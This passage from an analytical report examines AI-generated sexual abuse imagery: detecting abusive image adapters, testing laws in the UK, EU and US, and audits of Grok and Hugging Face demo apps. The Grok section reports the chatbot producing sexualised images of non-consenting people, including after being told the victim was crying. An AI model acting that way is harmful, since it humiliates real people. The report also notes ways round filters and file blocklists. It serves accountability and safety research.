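| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.21% |

The higher false-alarm rate for FLUX.1-dev may be related to the use of four noise samples instead of 512, a reduction made because of computing and security constraints. The classifier also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the adult sexual adapters as CSAM. Some of those labels may be correct, since the researchers did not know exactly what the adapters' makers had trained them on.

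A large site would have trouble with these false alarms. If users upload 100,000 harmless adapters and ten abusive ones in a month, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 1,000 wrong flags and ten correct ones. Moderators can't check doubtful cases by generating images, so they would have to rely on names, descriptions and sample images, or refer the files to the police.

There may also be a legal problem. After the last denoising step, the program probably holds a compressed picture that it does not decode. Mai and colleagues quote US Justice Department guidance that counts data convertible into an image as CSAM. A site should get legal advice on this before screening uploads.

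The method misses some kinds of danger by design. It does not cover two adapters that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and it has not been shown to work on complete models. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it also missed many sexual adapters that changed only the text encoder until the researchers probed that part as well. It does not recognise individuals either, so a site can't use it to find out that an adapter makes nudes of one particular woman.

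The biggest limitation of Gaussian probing for safe by design is that a developer can't use the present version to show that a new model is incapable of producing CSAM. The method helps a site catch model files that somebody built for abuse, but a general image model that never trained on CSAM may still be able to produce it by combining concepts it learned separately.

### Looking for the training pictures

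Other methods try to detect inappropriate fine-tuning data directly. Membership inference, for instance, tests whether a model was trained on a specific picture, often by checking whether it handles that picture unusually well. Mai and colleagues report that existing versions do not consistently achieve the very low false-alarm rates a court would need. These tests work better on small adapters that have nearly memorised their training pictures, as many abusive adapters have.

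The tester must already have the suspect picture. A hotline might have it, but a model-sharing site should not. Suriyakumar and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method that avoids generating images but needs sample pictures of the forbidden category. Gaussian probing instead needs examples of abusive adapters, which are also hard to obtain lawfully. However, once an authorised organisation has trained the classifier, a site can use it without holding the sample pictures or the example adapters.

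### Britain's testing defence

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could make CSAM, NCII or extreme pornography, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. It covers tests of whether a tool was built for prohibited material or can be used to make it, so tests of an ordinary photo editor would qualify.

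The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Government departments could also qualify. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make breaches punishable by a fine. The defence could also allow approved organisations to possess image generators built for child abuse, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

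The defence can cover making indecent images of children and creating intimate images of adults without consent. However, the Act's list of offences omits section 66I, the new offence that Mai and colleagues describe for tools that generate such images of adults. A tester who keeps a nudify tool may therefore need another defence, unless ministers use their power to extend the list.

Ministers have had the power to create the defence since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until they make regulations, which Parliament must approve. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November 2026 that the defence had not yet been implemented. The scheme therefore has no results to judge.

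When the scheme starts, it will permit tests but not require them. This will help companies that want to find their models' faults, but a company that would rather not know about them can choose not to apply. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Developers' own tests would still help them repair their models, but the public would find evidence more convincing if it came from a body that doesn't sell models.

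### The United States and the European Union

The US has no comparable exemption for CSAM or NCII. Federal law prohibits distributing NCII of adults but not creating it, so developers can test with consenting adults more easily than with anything involving children. Kale and colleagues want policymakers to let vetted institutions assess models securely, which would mean changing the law or finding a way to work with the police.

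The EU's ban on AI CSAM exempts people who have a legal right to handle the material, so the exemption helps a developer only if another law grants that right. Without such a law, a provider could be required to "reliably prevent" an output but have no lawful way to measure how often it occurs. The problem is smaller for adult NCII because the ban allows intimate pictures of people who have given explicit consent.

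### What an outside judge should ask for

A developer should first write down which attackers the model should withstand, and in particular whether they can change its weights, as Creţu and colleagues do. A developer who publishes the weights should assume that an attacker can change them and has a few photographs of the victim and some computing time. For a closed image editor, the threat model could be an attacker with one photograph, no access to the weights and 50 attempts before the provider suspends the account.

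The dataset audit should cover what the developer tried to remove, how many examples its filter missed in a sample that people checked, and roughly how many remain. For known CSAM, the developer can report the number of fingerprint matches without showing anyone an image. If the dataset is secret, an independent auditor can check the figures under a confidentiality agreement.

Unsafe output rates should be reported with the number of attempts and a confidence interval. OpenAI's Images 2.5 result was apparently one unsafe picture from 193 sexual prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 2.9%. An abuser would need 577 attempts for a 95% chance of getting an unsafe picture at the observed rate, but only 104 at the upper end of the interval. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a classifier that mislabels pictures or abusers who write better prompts than the testers did.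 Kale and colleagues warn that red-teaming prompts may not resemble what offenders type.

If the weights will be public, the judge should also see the unsafe output rate after increasing amounts of fine-tuning. Some of that fine-tuning should use harmless pictures, because training on them can restore erased concepts by accident. The developer can run these tests with lawful adult material and proxies, and should report how many pictures, training steps and hours of computing it took for the restriction to fail.

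Finally, the judge should ask how often the safeguards block harmless requests and how often the test's own classifier is wrong.

### What the signatories have disclosed

The companies that signed the 2024 principles promised to publish their progress. Thorn has issued several progress reports. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite the third, which covers November 2024 to January 2025, on the status of various measures at the participating organisations. Kale and colleagues, who include Thorn staff, summarise what the wider industry reports: some developers test proxies, while others avoid testing for AI CSAM. Red-teaming is less common on platforms that host other people's models. Developers usually describe their safety mechanisms only in general terms.

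Outsiders can verify some kinds of claim much more easily than others:

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Known abuse images are gone from the training data | Rarely, unless the dataset is public |
| Testers examined the model before release | Only if the company publishes the method and results, or gives outsiders access to repeat the tests |
| Pictures carry a label or watermark | Yes, if a detector is available |
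| The platform blocks abusive models | Partly: outsiders can find models that remain, but can't count those it blocked |

OpenAI has gone further than a general description by publishing failure rates for its image tools and figures showing the uneven accuracy of its abuse classifier. These figures are specific enough to criticise, but outsiders can't reproduce them without the prompts, the images and the company's judgements.

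Civitai has promised to assess models before hosting them. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that it uses a form of concept erasure in its own online generator, but still relies on users and outside organisations to report harmful models. Some platforms block files that match a list of known abusive models, but Kale and colleagues note that the usual fingerprints match only exact copies, so even a small change to a file is enough to avoid the block.

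## What happened in deployed systems

Most people who misuse an image tool do so in private, so outsiders can rarely count the results. xAI's chatbot Grok was an exception because users of the social network X could ask it to alter a photograph somebody had posted, and it replied publicly with the new picture. It posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December 2025, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Estimates of the sexualised share of the later images range from two-fifths to two-thirds. The episode is strong evidence that a product's design affects how much abuse it produces, but much weaker evidence about whether removing an ability from the model would have helped.

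### From 35,000 images a day to 490,000

The totals come from a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used records from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

Grok's editing feature launched on 29 December, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Use of the chatbot then surged, with many users asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

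Because the feature and the publicity arrived together, we can't tell how much of the fourteenfold rise came from each. The rise also includes images of every kind, not just sexualised ones. The two main estimates of sexualised images begin with the surge, so they don't show how common such images were before it.

### What counted as sexualised

Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified the images containing women, another classified those as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women, and 41% of 4.4 million is about 1.8 million.

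The second model was presumably OpenAI's free moderation model, since the article links to its documentation. If so, xAI could have run a similar check on each picture before posting it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It found 12,995 such images, or 65% of the sample, according to the CCDH table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all of Grok's images from those 11 days gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images.

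Two smaller counts help check the larger ones. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Average per day |
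| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% of images, 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images, 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images | No total |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

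The results agree more closely than they appear to. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If that share holds for images, about 43% of the images (0.53 × 0.81) showed a woman in minimal attire, which is close to the New York Times figure. CCDH's percentage is higher partly because it included men and children.

None of these figures is a count of NCII. CCDH couldn't tell whether the people shown had consented or whether the original photograph was already sexualised, according to an article on Newswav. The figures would have included an image made for a woman who asked Grok to change the colour of her own bikini. Many of the pictures would also fall outside the European ban, which doesn't cover ordinary swimsuits. Even if a large share of the images were harmless, Grok would still have posted hundreds of thousands that humiliated somebody. One woman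 replied to a picture of herself, saying she had not given permission and wanted it deleted at once.

### Estimating from 101 images

CCDH's estimate for children rests on far fewer images. It found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children in its sample of 20,000, a share of 0.505%. The published totals imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, so the estimate is

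(101 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300.

Each of the 101 images therefore stands for about 231 on X. Another random sample of the same size would have turned up a slightly different number. For a rare event the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, here about 10, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 images in the sample,

or about 19,000 to 28,000 in total. The estimate of 3 million is much more precise, with a sampling error of only about 31,000 either way, because it rests on nearly 13,000 images.

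Sampling error doesn't include mistakes in classifying the images, which matter more for the smaller number. If CCDH's AI-assisted analysis wrongly put one image in 1,000 into the child category, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Any images of children that it missed would make the estimate too low. Age is hard to judge from a picture, especially when the person looks 17 or 18.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the estimate as a minimum, stating that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of CCDH's range, and its category includes images of children in swimwear, which may or may not meet a legal definition. The lower end would still be 19,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

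X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible in posts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were gone.

### The January limits

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

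After the second limit, the public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Abusers can get around a rule about particular garments by requesting others. A rule against sexualising a stranger's photograph would have been harder to write and enforce, but it would have matched the harm more closely.

Neither limit applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. xAI had restricted it only where journalists and regulators could see the results. Some users probably took their requests to the app, and only xAI could say how many, so the fall on the public account is a poor measure of the fall in abuse.

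Officials mostly welcomed the changes. Ofcom called them "a welcome development", and the Philippines and Malaysia lifted blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully.

### 45 of 55, then 29 of 43

Reuters tested the restrictions on Grok and published the results on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the test. Nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

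Because the reporters were taking part in the test, they could send Grok the requests an abuser would make without creating an unwitting victim. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could have broken American law.

In the first batch, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. In one exchange Grok kept producing pictures after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying. Grok had all the information it needed to refuse, so the usual difficulty of guessing consent from a photograph does not explain these failures.

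In the second batch, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests (67%), down from 82% in the first batch. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the fall was random.

Chance is a real possibility. Suppose the true rate was the same both times. The best estimate of it is then the pooled rate, 74 of 98 or 75.5%, and the standard error of the difference between the batches is

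√[0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)] ≈ 0.088.

The observed difference of 14.4 percentage points is about 1.64 standard errors. By this approximation, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of three. About 140 requests in each batch would have been needed to detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Some requests followed others in the same conversation, so they weren't fully independent, and this calculation probably overstates the evidence for a change.

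The difference between the two rates would matter little to an abuser, who would need two attempts at the first rate and three at the second to have at least a 95% chance of getting a sexualised picture.

The comparison with other companies is much clearer. Reuters ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. The Independent does not report how many prompts were used. If each chatbot received all 55 from the first batch, a true success rate above about 5% would be unlikely, while a smaller test would leave higher rates plausible. But chance cannot explain the gap between 45 successes and none.

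When Grok failed to comply, it often did so without refusing. Sometimes it returned nothing, a generic error message or a picture of a different, apparently invented person. Its responses described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Some of the requests that Reuters counted as unsuccessful may therefore have failed for technical reasons, and a tester who recorded only whether an image appeared would have credited xAI with safeguards it didn't have.

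These results describe Grok in January 2026. They are a poor guide to its behaviour in December, since a company can change a filter or replace a model overnight.

### The investigations

The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January. On 3 December Vergnolle described it as "a critical stress test" for the Digital Services Act and argued that the Act's rules on systemic risk, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services, should have helped to prevent the scandal. If Vergnolle is right, the EU could already legally require X to assess the risks of an undressing tool before adding it to a platform where people post photos of themselves, and the new ban on nudification adds little unless somebody enforces it.

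In Britain, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. In the US, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent non-consensual explicit images, and California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop producing them.

Journalists could count millions of images on X only because the company had published them. In an investigation, a regulator with legal powers can also ask for the number of edits made in the private app, the share that a filter blocked, and the internal discussions before the launch.

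### Hugging Face's demos

Hugging Face is the leading site for sharing open-weight models, and it also hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", small apps that let anyone try a model in a web browser without installing it. A user with no technical skill can therefore reach an open-weight image editor as easily as a chatbot, through a page built by a third party. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an AI Forensics report published in July, examined the safeguards on these apps, what the underlying models can do, and what people asked for.

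A review of safeguards started with the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to read the source code of those that output images or video. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 3% had code that checked the output, mostly the old safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's prompt or photograph.

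A Space may send its requests to an outside service that runs its own filters, which the review of source code would have missed. Many of the apps do something other than edit photographs of people, so they may have less need for a nudity filter. But the tests of the models suggest that hidden filters had little effect.

For those tests, the researchers took the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request to undress her, without trying to bypass any safeguards. Seven of the nine produced a topless version. Because so few models were tested, the 95% interval for the share of similar models that would comply is wide, from about 40% to 97%. Still, these were among the first editors a visitor to the site would find, so the result matters even if they aren't typical of the rest.

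The two that didn't comply might have been unable to draw the body, or might have succeeded on the second attempt.

### What 1,081 requests asked for

To find out how people use such apps, Bouchaud and Semenzin built Spaces that looked like ordinary image editors but returned an error message when users submitted a photograph and a request. The researchers did not advertise the Spaces as sexual and logged nothing that could identify the users. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of the results.

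| Kind of request | Reported share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About three in five requests were to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Few were celebrities, and it is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people.

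The 73% figure is not necessarily a lower bound for what these apps process, although the researchers call it one because they had not marketed their Spaces as sexual. Someone whom ChatGPT has refused has a reason to try an unknown app, whereas a person who wants to remove the background from a product photograph can use almost any editor. Error messages may also have led determined users to reword and resubmit their requests, and removing duplicates would not have caught the reworded versions. Since the researchers sensibly kept no account details, we don't know whether the requests came from a thousand people or a hundred. The figure is good evidence that abuse is a common use of such Spaces, but not of its exact share across Hugging Face.

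On these Spaces, a filter that catches 99% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would have blocked about 648 of the 655 requests to sexualise a person and about four of the other 426. Where the mix of requests is similar, the objection that filters block too many harmless requests is much weaker.

### Hugging Face's answer

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to Hassan's letter, which relies on reporting by *Wired*, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted and was working on it. The company also reportedly said it had no technical means to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

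This defence has some merit. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, model publisher, app developer and compute provider may all be different parties. Each Space runs its author's code, and some send the work elsewhere. A single filter for 1.5 million different programs would be hard to build, and the audit doesn't show that every model on the site is unsafe.

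But a host can test an app without reading every request that passes through it. On 5 August AI Forensics reported that it had built a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can generate NCII, and had used it to find such apps on Hugging Face's Spaces. The update to the project page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), argues that deploying such a system would substantially reduce the risk. Hugging Face could start with the most popular image editors, ask the developers of any that fail the check to add a filter, and remove the apps if they refuse. This would not stop people who download a model from generating NCII, but it would remove the easiest way to do so.

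Hassan asked the company how many such tools it had identified and removed, and gave it until 20 August to reply. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

### Voices and videos

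Audits of voice tools show similar but smaller differences between companies. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports assessed voice-cloning products from six companies. Its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only required users to tick a box confirming that they had a legal right to the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder to clone somebody else's voice. Descript, for example, asked for a recorded consent statement.

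All six products are sold to imitate voices, so the audit compares only the checks each one places on cloning. A recorded statement of consent is harder for an abuser to get around than a checkbox, because the abuser needs the speaker to say particular words, or a convincing imitation of the speaker saying them. Consumer Reports tested whether it could make the clones, but not whether they fooled anyone or how often criminals used these products. The results are also more than 18 months old, which is a long time for this kind of software.

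The best-known outside test of OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, covered false news, not sexual images. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora to make videos advancing 20 false claims already circulating online. Sora produced videos for 16 of them (80%), 11 on the first attempt.

NewsGuard's figure measures something different from the one in OpenAI's own safety report, in which OpenAI's checks missed only 4.5% of unsafe videos in the category of political persuasion. OpenAI's figure covers only videos that broke its rules, whereas NewsGuard started with false claims, and a video that supports a false claim doesn't necessarily break a rule. Some of NewsGuard's videos showed an unnamed official or company spokesperson, so Sora's system for asking people's permission to use their likeness didn't apply. Such a video can mislead viewers even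 though it isn't a deepfake of any identifiable person.

The test therefore shows that a safeguard built around people's likenesses doesn't cover deception that can be done without them. It doesn't show that Sora's consent system failed, and it gives no estimate for sexual deepfakes, which OpenAI's rules treated much more strictly.

### Unable or unwilling

Reuters' comparison shows that capable image tools from four companies can produce opposite results from the same request. The three safer tools didn't necessarily lack the ability to make the picture. ChatGPT and Llama answered with explanations about consent and dignity, which is typical of a safeguard. A model that couldn't draw the picture would be more likely to return a bad one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its image tool could make convincing sexual deepfakes without its safeguards.

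Grok is also a poor test of removing an ability, because xAI never removed one. Removing nudity from the model probably wouldn't have prevented most of what happened. The counts include swimwear and underwear, and the user requests that reporters described were often for bikinis. A model trained without nude images could still put a classmate in a bikini, and developers can't filter out that ability without losing many ordinary uses, such as making images for clothing shops and holiday advertisements. A restriction on editing photographs of other people would have helped, as would a product that didn't publish the result under the victim's own post.

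The Hugging Face audit comes closest to separating the two kinds of protection, since hardly any of the apps had filters and the request was for actual nudity. The two editors that didn't comply would be the most informative cases, but it isn't clear from the published report whether they returned an image or a refusal. If they returned a clothed woman or a garbled body, their developers may have left something out of the training data or erased it from the model later. A refusal would mean that somebody had put a safeguard in front of a model that could produce nudity.

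A follow-up could run each editor many times on pictures of consenting adults, with any removable filter switched off, and record how each attempt failed. It would then have to repeat the test on open-weight editors after a small amount of fine-tuning. AI Forensics' prototype already identifies apps that can produce these images, so the apps it does not flag would be a good place to start.

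## Whether abuse falls or moves to other tools

When ChatGPT refuses a request, the user may give up or go to a nudify site. If everyone switched to such sites, a safer product would protect its maker but not the people in the photographs. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the people who run deepfake sites and collect AI models adapt quickly to restrictions. Weaker evidence suggests that a tool as convenient as Grok leads to abuse that would not otherwise have happened.

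### Switching tools or giving up

Displacement is misuse moving to another tool when somebody restricts the first one. Suppose a restriction prevents L abusive pictures at one tool and adds G pictures at others. The displacement rate is then

d = G / L,

and the total falls by L(1 − d). If a service prevents 1,000 pictures a day and its former users make 300 elsewhere, d is 0.3 and the total falls by 700. If d is 1, nothing changes except where people make the pictures. The rate can even exceed 1, for instance if news of a ban teaches people about a more permissive tool.

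One hypothesis is that abusers are determined, so d is close to 1. Another is that many people make a sexual deepfake only because a tool is in front of them, so d is close to 0. Each is probably true of some people, so the measured effect of a restriction depends on whether pictures or victims are counted. For example, ten determined users might each make 50 pictures of two women, while 90 casual users each make one picture of a different classmate. If a restriction stops all the casual users and none of the determined ones, the number of pictures falls by 15%, from 590 to 500, but the number of victims falls by 82%, from 110 to 20.

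### The ban at Civitai

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Many had names such as "Test model" that hid their purpose. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models after Transformer's journalists sent it the links.

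Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and users had re-uploaded roughly one in ten. This is clear evidence of displacement, but only for a minority of the models. The share of demand that moved may be larger, because people saving models had good reason to start with the popular ones. Wagner and Cetinic point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) that the ban also couldn't remove copies on people's own computers.

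But the re-uploaded models were harder to find, because searching for a woman's name on Hugging Face no longer led to the model of her. Users had to know about a separate index, which a 15-year-old with a grudge may not learn about, although a committed hobbyist will.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, describe what looks like an even faster migration. They collected 23,947 image models from eight sites, all advertised for purposes that major hosts prohibit or restrict. A large batch appeared on an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules. The archive publishes no content policy, and Civitai had removed 997 of the harmful models listed there.

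Everything on the archive is a copy from somewhere else, so the jump could have come from a bulk import by the archive rather than from people changing sites. New harmful uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which suggests that creators stayed. The jump is also weak evidence about deepfakes, because only 935 of the 23,947 models were for making images of real people.

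The archive depends heavily on Hugging Face to store its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore undo much of this displacement by acting against a few hundred accounts.

### How large the open supply was

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured the supply of deepfake models before the ban. By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a smaller set that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the deepfake models targeted women.

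The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of sexual deepfakes. Some people may have downloaded a model to make harmless fan art, and a single download could have been used to make thousands of nudes. Creators tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but they had a reason not to advertise that use because Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that nobody can count the resulting images from the platforms' data.

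Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a family of open-weight models that produced better images and was cheap to adapt. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 a month. They had been able to make such models with Stable Diffusion for two years, so the jump suggests that the better tool led to some of the uploads, though Civitai's general growth could explain part of the increase.

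This supply also limits what a single safer model can achieve. Of the harmful models in Wang and colleagues' collection whose makers named a base model, 79% were built on three groups of models: Illustrious, Pony and the early versions of Stable Diffusion. People who want sexual images can keep using these models.

### Tools that nobody meant to be safe

Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, argue that efforts to make mainstream models safe miss the tools that abusers use. They point to open-source face-swap programs, which date to 2017, and to nearly 200 nudify tools. They found that several safeguards recommended in a 2024 report by the US standards agency NIST, such as blocking keywords and testing adversarial prompts, depend on the user typing a request. A nudify tool may need only a photograph, and its operator intends it to produce nude images.

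They are right about filters, but their argument against removing an ability from open-weight models is weaker. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes these tools as typically built on general models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. If so, the developers of general models have some control over how good the next nudify tools will be. How much control they have is unknown, because the sites don't name their models. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian write in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that they know of no study tracing which models nudify tools use.

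Grok is also a problem for Ding and Suresh's argument. Eight months after they published it, this mainstream chatbot was producing millions of sexualised images of strangers.

### 6,700 an hour against 79

The best-known evidence that convenience matters is Genevieve Oh's 24-hour count from 5 to 6 January 2026. Grok posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the other top five websites for such content averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's story.

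The figure for Grok covers images that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", while the figure for the other sites covers only "new AI undressing images". It is also unclear whether the five other sites averaged 79 images an hour each or combined. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the combined figure, which would make Grok's output about 85 times as large. If each site averaged 79, the five produced 395 an hour and Grok's output was 17 times as large.

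Grok probably produced more undressing images than the five sites on either reading. Even if the five sites produced 395 images an hour, Grok would have matched them if just 6% of its sexualised images undressed somebody.

The comparison is much less informative about nudify tools, which normally deliver pictures to customers in private. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites that could make sexual images from uploaded photographs, with a combined 40.1 million unique visitors a month. If one in eight visitors made one picture a month, these sites would have matched Grok's hourly rate. Oh's count is therefore good evidence that Grok put a very large number of such images in public view, but it can't show that Grok made more of them than the nudify industry.

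Users' behaviour after X restricted Grok is more relevant to displacement. The Institute counted over 428,000 posts on X from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between the end of December and 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying in public.

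Some of these users probably moved to Grok's own app or to nudify sites. Others may have lost interest as the novelty faded, since the peak had passed before X introduced its second limit on 14 January. But neither the app nor the sites posted the picture under the woman's own photograph, where she and her followers would see it, as Grok had done on X. The Institute found that public humiliation was a common motive. A private tool is a worse substitute for someone with that motive, so d was probably below 1 for this kind of abuse.

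### Lawsuits, payments and app stores

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. The legal action covered 22 tools by the time Mantzarlis (2026) wrote *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Some sites closed, but Lakatos and Mantzarlis call the industry as a whole "remarkably resilient" in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

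Traffic figures support that description. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to one of the best-known sites had more than doubled from its earlier monthly average. The increase may have come from customers of closed rivals or from new customers. The industry was certainly advertising. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counts more than 25,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had promised a crackdown that June.

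Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because researchers define the industry differently. The ten busiest sites counted by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, five times Indicator's figure for its ten busiest sites. The Institute included face-swap sites and general editors that lacked adequate safeguards, so some of those visitors may have wanted something harmless. Its count of 40.1 million monthly visitors therefore can't be compared directly with the 24 million that Graphika counted at 34 providers in 2023.

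In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes. Some of the 28 nudify sites that the Institute examined closely offered what looked like ordinary card payments but sent the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Civitai had changed its rules under pressure over payments because it wanted to keep its mainstream payment services, but such pressure has less effect on a business willing to hide what it sells.

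App stores may have done better. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, which found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women or put them in minimal clothing. Users had downloaded them more than 705 million times. Both companies removed dozens of apps after press coverage. The Institute could still easily find nudify apps in March, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. This made the tools harder to discover, which should matter most to casual users, but without figures on how many of the apps' users turned to websites, it doesn't show that abuse fell.

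### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sharing and commissioning sexual deepfakes. It grew out of a ban, launching about a week after Reddit closed its deepfake forum in 2018. It shut down in early May 2025, when a company it relied on stopped serving it, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

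Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether these two events reduced activity on three other forums: 4chan and two sites that they call A and B. They used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the events:

1. For each section of a forum devoted to sexual deepfakes, they gathered weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025.
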